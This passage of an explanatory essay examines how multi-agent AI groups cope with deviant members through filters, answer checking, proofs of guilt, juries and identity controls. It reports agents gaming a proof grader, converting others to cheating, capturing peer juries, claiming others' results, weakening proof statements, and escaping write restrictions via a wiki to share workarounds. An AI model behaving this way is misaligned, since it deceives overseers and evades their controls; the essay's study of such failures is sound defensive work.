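| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | −51.4 | −3.8 |

The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents all solved every problem in HMMT-25, a set from a student maths competition, before they exchanged any messages. After the discussion, the majority of them was right on 10.0 per cent of the problems with CP-WBFT and on 93.3 per cent with Self-Anchored Consensus. Self-Anchored Consensus therefore limited the harm from communication here but did not improve on the agents' first answers. A plain vote on those first answers would have been right every time, because four correct answers outnumber three wrong ones, and it would have taken a small fraction of the computation.

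The method did raise scores on MATH-500, from about 43 per cent to between 55 and 60 for the weak agents, and from 68 to 71 or 72 for the strong ones. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, the weak agents also gained, but the strong ones lost between 5 and 10 points.

Each adversary in these tests sent a saved answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, which an agent that solves the problem itself can easily reject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only this one behaviour. Adversaries and weak agents together never made up more than three of the seven members. The experiments therefore do not show whether a group can survive a deviant majority, or what happens when a deviant argues well for a wrong answer.

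More determined deviants can do damage even when they are few. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested DecentLLMs and both versions of CP-WBFT with two malicious agents in a group of ten and found all three vulnerable. A rule that picks the answer most similar to most of the others held up, but it still works only if most agents are honest.

### Counting agents and checking answers

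Three deviants among seven agents exceed the limit of one third, and six far exceed it. Neither result contradicts the theorem. In the proof for three agents, A needs a number that only C knows and can rely only on messages. When the task is a maths problem, every agent has the question, so A can work out the answer or check one that another agent proposes. This gives A evidence that no deviant can alter.

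Suppose a group must find a factor of 8,051 other than 1 and the number itself. Ninety-nine deviants report that there is none, and one agent sends 83. Any honest agent can divide 8,051 by 83, get exactly 97, and ignore the other ninety-nine reports. Checking answers works with any number of deviants as long as one agent sends a good answer and the check is sound, whereas a method that counts agents needs enough of them to be honest. Software tests and programs that verify mathematical proofs are checks of this kind.

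Checking answers does not guarantee that agents agree, because a question can have several right answers. If the task is to find a factor of 8,051, for example, both 83 and 97 are correct, and a deviant could send 83 to one honest agent and 97 to another. The group still needs a consensus protocol to choose between them, and the usual limits on consensus apply to that choice. When a question has only one right answer, all honest agents that find it agree without a protocol.

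Checking an answer also helps less when it is as hard as solving the problem. In Self-Anchored Consensus, the model solves the problem before it scores anyone else's answer, so a strong agent has little to learn from its neighbours. A weak agent gains if it can recognise a good answer that it could not have found itself. The weak agents' improvement on MATH-500 may be an example, although they could also see which remaining answer was most common.

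DecentLLMs combines the two approaches. It checks the workers' answers but relies on numbers to protect against dishonest evaluators, so it still needs most evaluators to be honest.

### A guarantee that depends on the scorer

A reliable agent here is one that neither attacks nor produces faulty answers. Lee and colleagues prove that if each reliable agent has at most *f* deviant neighbours and the network is (*f* + 1)-robust, then every answer a reliable agent keeps after applying their filter has a score at least as high as the lowest score the agent gives to any reliable agent's answer, including its own.

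To see why, suppose the agent kept an answer that it scored below all the reliable ones. That answer must come from a deviant, and it also scored below the agent's own. The filter would have removed it unless at least *f* other answers scored as low or lower. Those would have to come from deviants too, so the agent would have at least *f* + 1 deviant neighbours, which is more than the assumption allows.

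Robustness serves a separate purpose by giving every agent at least *f* + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer survives the filter. It also ensures that some agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, after every agent has dropped up to *f* incoming links, though the theorem does not guarantee that this agent is honest.

The guarantee applies to the scores an agent assigns, not to whether the answers are true. If an agent scores the reliable answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a deviant's answer scored 0.35 may remain. A wrong answer that the agent scores 0.95 will always remain, and the prompt then lists it near the top with an instruction to prefer it.

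Xu, Ounis and colleagues found the same dependence in their work on climate claims. Their protocol used an embedding model to judge which explanations to certify with the group's verdict. In the pilot, it certified a decision on all ten claims, and every decision included faulty reasoning that deviants gave in support of the majority's verdict. They concluded that the instrument that judges the content matters more than the protocol around it.

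A scorer can also fail because the agent's values have drifted. Suppose an agent in the staffing task has come to prioritize low wage costs. It gives its own proposal of 9 workers a score of 0.9 and the well-founded proposals of 18 a score of 0.2. It then follows Self-Anchored Consensus correctly, but discards up to *f* of the sound proposals and keeps any other proposal that saves money. If code applied W-MSR instead, it would discard the same extremes whatever the agent's values. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure in agents that are merely overconfident, which give correct answers low scores and can remain wrong. Further rounds may not correct such an agent because it judges every round with the same model.

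Separate evaluators would make an agent less dependent on its own judgement, but only if most of them are sound and do not share blind spots. It is also harder to establish that they are sound without an answer key. Zheng and colleagues' hidden-level probe did well on the safety task, but it had learned from responses already labelled as appropriate or not, so its standard came from outside the group. If a collective has to decide which of two policies is fairer and has no such labels, its members can score the proposals only by their own values, which may be what has gone wrong.

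Other questions have a correct answer that most of the group cannot check. In the staffing task, one agent may propose 20 workers because of a large new order that only it knows about. The others can judge whether an order of that size would require 20 workers, but they cannot tell from the message whether the order exists. On that point they are in the same position as A in the three-agent proof. A more capable model would not help them, because they would need to see the order itself.

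## The case for detecting and expelling deviant agents

Trimming filters and scoring rules both leave deviants in the group. When the honest agents discard a deviant's message, the deviant can send another in the next round, and they have to guard against it again. A third view is that the group should find its deviants, undo their work and remove them.

Expelling deviant agents restores the group's margin of safety. Suppose seven agents use a protocol that tolerates two deviants. If two are deviant and a third becomes so, the protocol's guarantee no longer holds. If the group had expelled the first two, the remaining five could still tolerate one. A group that expels deviants as they appear can therefore survive more of them in total than it could tolerate at once.

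Expelling an honest agent is a worse mistake than discarding its estimate, because the group loses everything the agent would have contributed later. Expulsion therefore requires strong evidence that an agent is deviant, and researchers in distributed computing have worked out when a group can obtain it.

### Proof from conflicting signatures

*Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) defines a proof of guilt as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused member had followed the protocol. A protocol is accountable if every break in agreement produces such proofs against some of the members responsible.

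In the Polygraph protocol, two honest members who reach different decisions can identify culprits themselves, but the amount of communication grows with the fourth power of the group's size. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed in *BFT Protocol Forensics* that some widely used protocols can expose culprits with little overhead. One is PBFT, in which a decision needs votes from 2*f* + 1 of the 3*f* + 1 members.

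Suppose three of a group's seven members are deviant, and the group uses a version of PBFT in which members sign every message. With seven members, the protocol tolerates only two deviants, and a decision needs five votes. The three deviants vote for plan X together with two of the honest members, and for plan Y together with the other two. Both plans now have five votes, so honest members can end up with different decisions. But anyone who compares the two lists of signatures will find the same three names on both. An honest member votes only once per round, so those three must be deviant.

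In general, any two sets of 2*f* + 1 members out of 3*f* + 1 have at least *f* + 1 members in common, so the evidence proves that more than a third of the group is guilty. Deviants can also break agreement without voting twice in the same round. A PBFT member that has committed to plan X must report this to later leaders. A deviant can sign the commitment and then report only an older one, which misleads honest members into approving Y. The signed commitment and the signed report together prove its guilt.

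Sheng and colleagues proved that this works with up to 2*f* deviants. A larger group can reach 2*f* + 1 votes by itself and so complete the incriminating step without any honest member receiving the messages.

Small design choices can destroy the evidence. One version of PBFT replaces some signatures with authentication codes, which show the recipient who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have computed the same code. Sheng and colleagues proved that this version may yield no proof against anyone. They also compared three versions of another protocol, HotStuff, that differ only in one piece of information attached to a vote. Two of them expose *f* + 1 culprits, while the third is guaranteed to expose only one.

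Designing a group to tolerate more deviants can also limit how many it can identify. Signatures and synchronous rounds let a group of only 2*f* + 1 agents tolerate *f* deviants, but Sheng and colleagues proved that no protocol for such a group can guarantee proof against more than one culprit. The overlap argument suggests why, since two majorities of *f* + 1 may share only one member.

Some groups may prefer to rely on detection alone. Raft and Paxos, two common protocols, tolerate members that stop working but not members that lie, so a single deviant can break agreement. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds an audit to such protocols. If agreement breaks, the audit identifies at least one member that violated the protocol and provides proof. This adds less overhead than tolerating deviants, but it makes sense only if the group can repair the damage afterwards.

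### Expelling the culprits and restarting

Honest members may receive different evidence at different times, so they still have to agree on whom to expel. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden give a procedure that needs no outside administrator. When members detect conflicting decisions, they stop and send one another their records. A leader then proposes a list of provably guilty members to remove and a version of the record to restart from. Only members not on the list may vote on the proposal. If they do not approve it, another leader takes over.

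The vote is safe because expelling the proven culprits leaves an honest majority, provided that deviants initially made up less than two thirds of the group. Suppose 60 of 100 members are deviant and the protocol tolerates 33. If the deviants break agreement, the evidence proves the guilt of at least 34 of them, and expelling those 34 leaves at most 26 deviants among 66 members. The restarted protocol tolerates 21, so the remaining deviants may break agreement again. Doing so would expose at least 22 more, and expelling them would leave at most four deviants among 44 members.

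Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that deviants can break agreement at most once if they make up less than five ninths of the group, and at most twice if they make up less than two thirds. Their procedure requires a known limit on message delays around the time of an attack. A decision that has stood for twice that limit is final, but the group may have to undo more recent ones. Without such a limit, no procedure can bound how far back the group may have to undo decisions.

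Undoing a deviant's work is harder when agents exchange arguments. A group can delete an entry from a ledger, but a language-model agent that has read a false argument may have copied it into its notes and drawn further conclusions from it. The group would have to find and remove those copies and conclusions too.

### Why bad content leaves no proof

These proofs cover only breaches of protocol. For example, the staffing agent whose values had drifted towards low wage costs proposed 9 workers, but an honest agent that knew about a cancelled order might have proposed 9 too. The message is therefore consistent with following the protocol, and its signature proves only who sent it.

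Later messages can reveal more if the protocol prescribes them exactly. Under W-MSR with equal weights, an agent's second value follows from its first value and the ones it received. If the group keeps a signed record of all messages, anyone can redo the calculation and show that an agent sending 100 in every round has broken the rule, though they still have to take its starting value on trust. If a language model chooses the next number, as in Anand and Pappas's experiment, the protocol doesn't prescribe a particular value, so there is no calculation to redo.

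A group can make violations in the content of agents' answers provable by adding a checkable requirement to its rules. If every answer must come with a proof that a program can verify, an agent that submits an invalid proof has broken the rules.

### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

"AI Agents Can Self-Govern", a Google DeepMind paper posted on 4 December 2026, studied a group in this position. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and shared a library of proofs. Most of the agents ran Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon models. They worked in Lean 4, a formal language that lets software check whether a proof is valid. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

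Without governance, fraudulent proofs made up 44 to 50 per cent of all proofs and accumulated in the library. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes how cheating had also spread through an earlier DeepMind swarm. When the new system let agents review one another's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof in the tests and expelled every offender. They sanctioned no honest agents, and nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

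This is strong evidence that agents will police a group when they have the means, but mathematics is unusually well suited to it. A juror who doubts a proof can run the checker instead of trusting the accuser or the accused. Jurors who check the same file get the same result, whatever their values, so the check exposes false accusations as well as false proofs.

Even in mathematics, automated checking has limits. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that using the proof checker Lean does not ensure that an agent has proved the statement it was given. An agent asked to prove a claim for all numbers might rewrite it to cover only one, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker claim. The paper's system therefore also checks which axioms a proof depends on and passes each verified proof to a fresh reviewer.

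Agents can also misbehave in places the rules do not cover. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a population of AI research agents organised into labs. One agent listed the jobs running on the labs' shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited its results. The society's institutions did not govern the shared computers, because they covered only the resources they had been designed to track.

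### How a coalition captures a jury

EconoTimes reports that in DeepMind's system, a dishonest coalition of around half the agents could take over juries of peers and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

A simple model shows why half is the critical share of deviants. Suppose a jury decides by majority vote, and each juror is drawn at random from the whole group. If 30 per cent of the group is deviant, a jury of five has a deviant majority about 16 per cent of the time, and a jury of 25 about 2 per cent. If half the group is deviant, the chance is 50 per cent for any odd number of jurors. Above half, a larger jury is more likely to have a deviant majority. With 60 per cent deviants, the chance is 68 per cent for five jurors and 85 per cent for 25.

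Expulsions then increase the lead of whichever side is ahead. If 50 deviants among 100 agents expel ten honest ones, the deviants' share rises to 56 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent if the honest agents expel ten deviants first. Trimming does not have this tipping point, because discarding an honest agent's estimate does not remove that agent from the next round.

The choice of jurors therefore matters a great deal. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes using several separate panels, drawn by lot for limited terms, as starting points for deciding whom to trust. The system calculates a score from each panel and takes the median, so a coalition that captures fewer than half of the panels cannot move the result outside the range of the other panels' scores. *AgentCity* (2026) instead leaves judgement to humans, while agents write the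 rules and software carries them out.

### One half and one third

The figure for DeepMind's agents is above the classical theory's one-third limit, but the two numbers measure different things. The one-third limit covers every strategy the deviants could use, and it applies when messages are unsigned or may arrive late.

In DeepMind's tests, coalitions gained control of juries when they made up about half of the agents. Peer juries are therefore unsafe against coalitions of that size, but the tests don't establish that they are safe against every coalition of 40 per cent. A cleverer coalition might behave well until it happened to get a majority on a jury, and only then start accusing honest agents.

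The closer comparison is with the one-half limit, which applies when a shared record, such as the library, prevents equivocation. At that limit, if each half of the group accuses the other of fraud, counting votes cannot show who is right.

A Lean check can show that an agent's proof is valid, but the jury still decides by vote, so a coalition can expel an honest agent despite its valid proof. A designer could avoid this by using the Lean result as the verdict whenever it settles the case, and leaving only the remaining cases to juries.

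### Who keeps the record

Proofs of guilt and juries both need a trustworthy record of what happened. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested who should keep it. They simulated a town whose agents could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. All the agents ran on Grok models, because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier, similar simulation. They ran the simulation 79 times across four studies.

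In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations. There were no crimes when an honest organisation hosted the record, but a cheating host let through 71 crimes by its own agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents.

The alternative was a shared record of signed entries that each organisation checked for itself. In ten runs with this record, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions.

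The agents did not defend themselves against the dishonest host. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have. A group cannot count on its members to notice that whoever judges their reports is corrupt.

Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, though they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents could not attack the protocol itself.

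### Punishment, prevention and removal

Their results also suggest that punishment is unlikely to reform a deviant. Proof from the record did make reports more effective. When victims could file reports from anywhere, the record confirmed 92 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent when the group relied on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs.

But sanctions had no observable effect on the agents that received them. In the study where agents reported offenders, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them. One agent, whose prompt had pushed it towards crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so the finding is based mostly on that agent's behavior.

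Blocking crimes in advance worked much better. Under a strict rule that refused harmful actions, the program stopped all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. Blocking works only for actions that a fixed rule can recognise. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that their system cannot decide whether a permitted message misleads the agents that read it.

Expulsion also stops an offender whatever its attitude to punishment, but agents may be reluctant to vote for it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a fishery and voted on laws they had written as computer code. They often proposed removing a member, but only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed when the preview of the law named the victim. In a controlled test, voters approved the same law 8 per cent of the time if it named someone to be removed at once, and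 55 per cent of the time if the removal would happen only in a future crisis.

Rehm's controlled test was about removing an agent to save a scarce resource, and agents may be more willing to expel a proven cheat, as DeepMind's agents were. The test is still a reason to set the penalty before anyone knows who will face it.

### When the offence is a matter of judgement

No program can check whether a staffing plan fairly balances wages and workload. A jury can discuss the question, but if most of its members have come to care only about wages, they could follow every procedure and expel the one agent that still objects.

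A jury that treats an unusual proposal as a sign of deviance might also expel an honest agent whose unusual information the group needs most, such as the one that knows about the large new order. DeepMind's agents did not make this mistake, but an honest agent there could defend itself with a proof that anyone could check, while the agent that knows about the order may have no evidence beyond its word.

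The group can make some of these disputes checkable by writing the rules in advance. It could set a minimum number of workers per shift, or require agents to attach the order behind an unusual estimate and expel any agent that forges an order. When a disagreement remains a matter of judgement, giving an agent's proposals less weight is safer than expelling the agent, because the group can restore the weight if the agent turns out to be right.

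## When deviants are many or recruit others

Trimming filters, votes and juries all rely on the number of deviants staying within a limit, *f*, but the mathematics doesn't ensure that it will. AI agents can persuade and imitate one another, and some can create new agents, so critics doubt that any fixed limit will hold.

### One deviant over the limit

As the earlier example with two deviants showed, *f* + 1 deviant neighbours that all send the same extreme value can pull an honest agent outside the range of the honest agents' values, because one copy of that value gets through the agent's filter in every round.

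The damage can spread to agents with no more than *f* deviant neighbours. In the ring of 1,000 agents described earlier, each agent hears from the five before it, every fifth agent is deviant, and *f* = 1. Suppose the 800 honest agents have agreed on 1 and the 200 deviants all send 100. Each honest agent receives a single 100, discards it and stays at 1.

If the agent directly after one of the deviants also turns deviant and sends 100, four honest agents hear from two deviants each. Each of the four discards one 100, averages the other with four 1s and moves to 20.8. In the following round, the next honest agent along the ring receives one 100 and four values of 20.8. It discards the 100, averages the rest with its own value of 1 and moves to 16.84, although only one of its neighbours is deviant.

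An honest agent whose value is outside the range affects its neighbours much as a deviant would, even though it follows the rule exactly. Any agent still at 1 that hears from a deviant and at least one such neighbour receives at least two high values but can discard only one. The error therefore spreads around the whole ring, and one extra deviant eventually moves all 799 remaining honest agents off the value they had agreed on.

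Exceeding the limit does not always lead to failure, because the theorems assume the worst deviants could do. With *f* = 1, a filter removes the highest and lowest values. Two deviants would defeat it if they both sent 100, but if they send 100 and −100, every honest agent discards both values. Anand and Pappas's filter also worked against more deviants than the classical limit allows.

Wang, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents*, give an example with six agents on a network that does not meet the conditions of their theorems. One agent at a time is deviant, in a fixed rotation among four of them, and it always sends −1. One honest agent starts at 3 and the others at 1. The agent at 3 moves halfway towards 1 every four rounds, so the group converges anyway. A less predictable deviant might have prevented this, so a designer who relies on convergence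 outside the theorems' conditions is assuming that later deviants will be no cleverer than those tested.

### A swarm in which cheating spread

A September 2026 Google DeepMind case study by Paglieri and colleagues shows how quickly the number of deviants can change. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library that stored every proof an automatic grader accepted.

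In the first 57 minutes the agents proved 37 conjectures properly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader. Within 27 minutes the group had submitted false proofs of the other 34, and the grader had accepted them all.

Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation, and five refused at first but then joined in. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed the cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

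The five converts had reasons to change their minds. One agent concluded that the ban was a "bluff" after it saw others break it without consequences. The rules also rewarded speed, because each conjecture closed to everyone else as soon as one agent had an accepted proof. Honest agents wasted computation on conjectures that a cheating agent then closed with a fraction of the effort. These reasons grew stronger as more agents cheated, so the number of deviants depended partly on how many there already were, which a fixed *f* does not account for.

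Fourteen deviants among 100 agents is well below the classical limit of 33, but the agents were not running a consensus protocol. A proof entered the library if the grader accepted it, so one cheat was enough to corrupt a component that every agent read.

There could also have been more than 14 deviants. Only 38 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of them (37 per cent) exploited it. If the other 62 had found out and exploited it at the same rate, the group would have had about 37 deviants, which is over the limit. This estimate is rough, since the agents that noticed the flaw may not have been typical. However, the cheating ended because the group ran out of conjectures, so there is no reason to treat 14 as a ceiling.

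The objectors outnumbered the cheaters but could not stop them. They warned other agents, boycotted the work and proposed repairs to the grader. They also filed complaints through a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. Clark notes that the objectors had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or sanction the agent that submitted it. In the later experiment described above, "AI Agents Can Self-Govern" (December 2026), DeepMind let agents review one another's work and impose sanctions.

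A designer who estimated *f* by testing agents one at a time would probably have missed the converts, because they refused to cheat until they saw others succeed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from three other cases that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. In one of those cases, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

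### How large a minority has to be

DeepMind's agents had something to gain by cheating, but agents may also follow a deviant minority simply to coordinate with it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) measured how large such a minority has to be for other agents to follow it.

In their game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last few interactions, and its prompt did not mention a larger group. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure.

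Groups with no history tended to settle on a particular one of the two letters, and it was the same letter for all four models. To test how stable a convention was, Ashery and colleagues started every agent in a group on one letter and then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
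|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups switched letters when about a fifth of their members were committed to the change, close to the quarter that an earlier laboratory experiment found for people. This threshold varied much more among the other models. In Llama 3 groups, a single committed agent among 48 could overturn the less favoured letter, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned it without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups kept the favoured letter until two thirds of the agents were committed against it.

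A designer cannot take a single value of *f* from these results, because the threshold depends on the model and on what the minority promotes. The measured thresholds may also be too high for groups that run for a long time, because with three of the four models a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 rounds. A smaller one might succeed eventually. All four models are now old, and the letters had no meaning, so the experiment does not show how large a minority must be to change an agent's view on a question that matters.

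Code could prevent such a takeover if every agent saw everyone's choice. Suppose 24 agents record the two letters as 0 and 1, all the honest ones start at 0, and a program applies W-MSR with *f* = 11. Up to 11 committed agents could keep sending 1 without changing any honest agent's value, because each honest agent would discard every 1 it received. That covers every case in the table for groups of 24 except the 16 committed agents with Llama 2. But the rule would also stop the group from adopting a better convention that a minority had discovered.

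### Faults that move

The set of deviant machines can change over time, for example when an administrator cleans one machine while malicious software infects another. *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (Tseng, 2017) uses this example to motivate the theory of mobile Byzantine faults. In this theory, at most *f* machines are deviant in any round, but they can be different machines each round, so every machine may be deviant at some point.

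Ordinary trimming can fail under these conditions even though the number of deviants never exceeds *f*. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent may still hold and send a corrupted value after the fault has left it. Up to 2*f* wrong values can then circulate, and a filter that removes *f* from each end may miss some. W-MSR agents also always keep their own value, which is unsafe for an agent that has just recovered. Wang and colleagues therefore have such agents discard their own value or treat it like any other agent's.

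The number of agents a group needs depends on what recovering agents do. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016) derived this number for deviants that can equivocate in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, and Wang and colleagues derived it for deviants that send everyone the same value. Both sets of figures are for complete networks.

| What a recovering agent does | Agents needed if deviants equivocate | Agents needed if they do not |
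|---|---|---|
| Recovers before it next sends anything | 3*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| Knows it was corrupted and stays silent for a round | 4*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |
| Does not know, and sends its corrupted value to everyone | 5*f* + 1 | 4*f* + 1 |
| Does not know, and sends contradictory messages that the deviant prepared | 6*f* + 1 | Does not arise |

Bonomi and colleagues derived the middle column from an older formula for trimming rules, *n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *b*. Here *a* is the number of agents that may equivocate, *s* is the number that send the same wrong value to everyone, and *b* is the number that fail obviously, such as by sending nothing. The current deviants can equivocate, so they contribute 3*f*. The recovering agents add *f* if they stay silent, 2*f* if they broadcast a corrupted value, and 3*f* if they equivocate.

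They also proved that a group needs at least that many agents under these rules. For example, with four agents and *f* = 1, one agent may be deviant while another is silent during recovery. Only three then take part, so the earlier argument about one liar among three applies.

Tseng lowered the second requirement. The bound of 4*f* + 1 holds for rules in which agents remember only their current value, but ⌈7*f*/2⌉ + 1 agents are enough if they also remember the previous round. With *f* = 10, that is 36 agents instead of 41.

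His method alternates between rounds in which agents exchange values and rounds in which they exchange lists of the values they received. In the second kind of round, an agent that has just recovered also "confesses", which tells the others to ignore what it sent before. An agent accepts a value only if at least *n* − *f* members either confirm it or confess, and it can trim fewer values when many are missing. The method works only if agents can tell that they were corrupted, and an agent whose goals have drifted may not consider itself corrupted.

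Incomplete networks need more links too. Wang and colleagues require the network to be (4*f* + 1, 2*f* + 1)-robust if recovering agents know their state and stay silent for two rounds. For *f* = 1, the network must be (5, 3)-robust, compared with (2, 2)-robust when the same agent stays deviant throughout. Under LeBlanc and colleagues' rule for adding agents to a network, each new agent would need seven links instead of three.

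All these results require a limit on the number of deviants at once, so agents must recover at least as fast as the fault spreads. They do not cover a group in which more agents become deviant while the earlier deviants remain so, as seems to have happened in DeepMind's swarm.

### Cheap copies

Theorists limit the number of deviants in the whole network, the number among each agent's neighbours, or the fraction of those neighbours that are deviant. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) gives network conditions for all three limits. Each limit assumes that one member counts only once, but a deviant that can create new agents can add to the count without recruiting existing ones.

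*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines what happens when one entity, such as a computer, presents many identities to others. This is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a group has 95 honest agents and five deviants, and each deviant passes as ten agents. The group then appears to have 145 members, 50 of them deviant. That is more than a third, although only one in 20 of the real agents is deviant.

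A group can try to detect copies by setting a task meant to be too demanding for one entity to do twice at once, such as solving a hard computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that this gives only weak protection, because an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can solve ten puzzles and present ten identities. The group must also test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and collect as many identities as it likes.

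Deviants can also exploit a rule that lets members vouch for newcomers. If three members are enough to admit a newcomer, three deviants can admit an unlimited number of false identities. Even one deviant with minimal resources can get several admitted if honest members do their checks at different times. With 99 honest members, for example, it can present a different identity to each of 33 groups of three, and each group will vouch for the identity it tested.

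AI agents are especially easy to copy, since a new copy may need only a set of instructions and some rented computing time. The copies need not look alike. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect AI swarms in online debate to maintain thousands of distinct personas that adapt to the responses they get, whereas older networks of automated accounts repeated one script. Honest agents therefore cannot count on spotting copies by their style.

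Douceur concluded that a large system cannot prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions unless a trusted authority certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers on the problem either recommended certification or offered no solution. It also points out that the authority must ensure that each entity gets only one identity, and that Douceur gave no method for this.

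### Keeping the number below *f*

A company that runs all its own agents can act as the authority. Its software can issue a signing key to each agent and reject messages from anyone else. If agents may create helpers, the software can count each agent and its helpers as one member, so a deviant gains no votes by creating them. Preventing extra votes is much harder in an open network where agents belong to many owners, because one owner may register 20 agents under different names. An authority there would have to certify owners and give each owner one vote.

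Controlled membership does not prevent recruitment. All 100 agents in DeepMind's swarm were legitimate members, and the cheating began among them.

An operator can also restore agents from a clean state at regular intervals, which would put the theory of mobile faults into practice. Bonomi and colleagues assume that each process keeps a correct copy of its program in memory that an attacker cannot alter. For an AI agent, the clean copy would include the model and its original instructions, but the agent's notes are harder to handle. The Next Web reports that the agent that found the grader's flaw recorded it for use in future runs, and that others copied the method into their own reference files. Keeping those notes after a reset would leave the agents ready to cheat again, but erasing them would also erase honest work.

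Resets must also keep pace with the spread of cheating. The number of cheats in DeepMind's swarm rose from one to 14 in at most 27 minutes. If the growth rate was constant, each cheat led to another about every ten minutes on average. To stop the growth, an operator would have had to reset cheats within about ten minutes of when they started cheating, and keep them from learning the method again from the library.

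Shared memory spread the false proofs faster than private messages could have, which is a reason to limit it. However, the objectors discovered the fraud by reading the same library, and they used the board to warn others. According to The Next Web, the researchers think cutting off communication would have removed this scrutiny without preventing the cheating.

Agents may also find their own channels of communication. Clark describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left about 18,000 messages there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

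A designer could instead keep the library open to inspection but delay the use of new entries. Agents could examine a proof at once, but not build on it or claim credit until a separate check had confirmed it. The cheating spread in 27 minutes, so even an hour's delay would have given the objectors time to act if someone had read their complaints.

The remaining option is to choose a larger *f*. To tolerate 14 deviants, the number of cheats in DeepMind's swarm, a group on a complete network needs at least 43 members if the deviants can equivocate. If faults can also move between agents, the minimum rises to between 57 and 85, depending on what recovering agents do. This increase doesn't apply if agents recover before they next send anything.

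On a sparser network, tolerating more deviants mainly requires more links. For 100 agents to tolerate one deviant in each neighbourhood, 295 links are enough, as shown earlier. To tolerate 14 in each neighbourhood, the same method starts with a complete network of 57 agents and gives each of the other 43 agents 29 links, for a total of 2,843 links. Relaying messages, as Yuan and Ishii propose, can reduce the number of links needed but adds traffic. An agent with 29 neighbours may discard 28 of the values it receives, so it learns very little from its neighbours in each round.

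A large *f* requires even more agents when plans contain several numbers. With ten numbers and 14 deviants, exact agreement inside the convex hull of the honest agents' values requires 155 agents, more than DeepMind's swarm contained. Even for a single number, no setting of *f* protects 100 agents against 34 deviants if messages are unsigned and deviants can send conflicting messages to different agents.

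## Deviance small enough to pass the filter

A deviant does not have to send extreme numbers. In the same group of four fully connected agents, with *f* = 1 and honest starting values of 0, 4 and 8, suppose the deviant always sends 8. The agent at 0 discards one of the two 8s it receives and moves to 4. The agent at 4 discards the 0 and one 8 and moves to 6. The agent at 8 receives nothing above its own value, so it discards only the 0, averages 4, 8 and 8, and moves to 6.67. After the next round the honest agents are at 5.56, 6.33 and 6.33, and the group settles at 6.33.

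When the deviant sent 100, the group settled at 6, so sending 8 did slightly more damage. The agent at 8 discarded the 100 but kept the deviant's 8, so its average stayed higher.

| The deviant always sends | The honest agents settle at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 6.33 |

Without a deviant, the honest agents would settle at 4. One deviant can move the outcome as low as 1.67 or as high as 6.33, a span of more than half the honest range.

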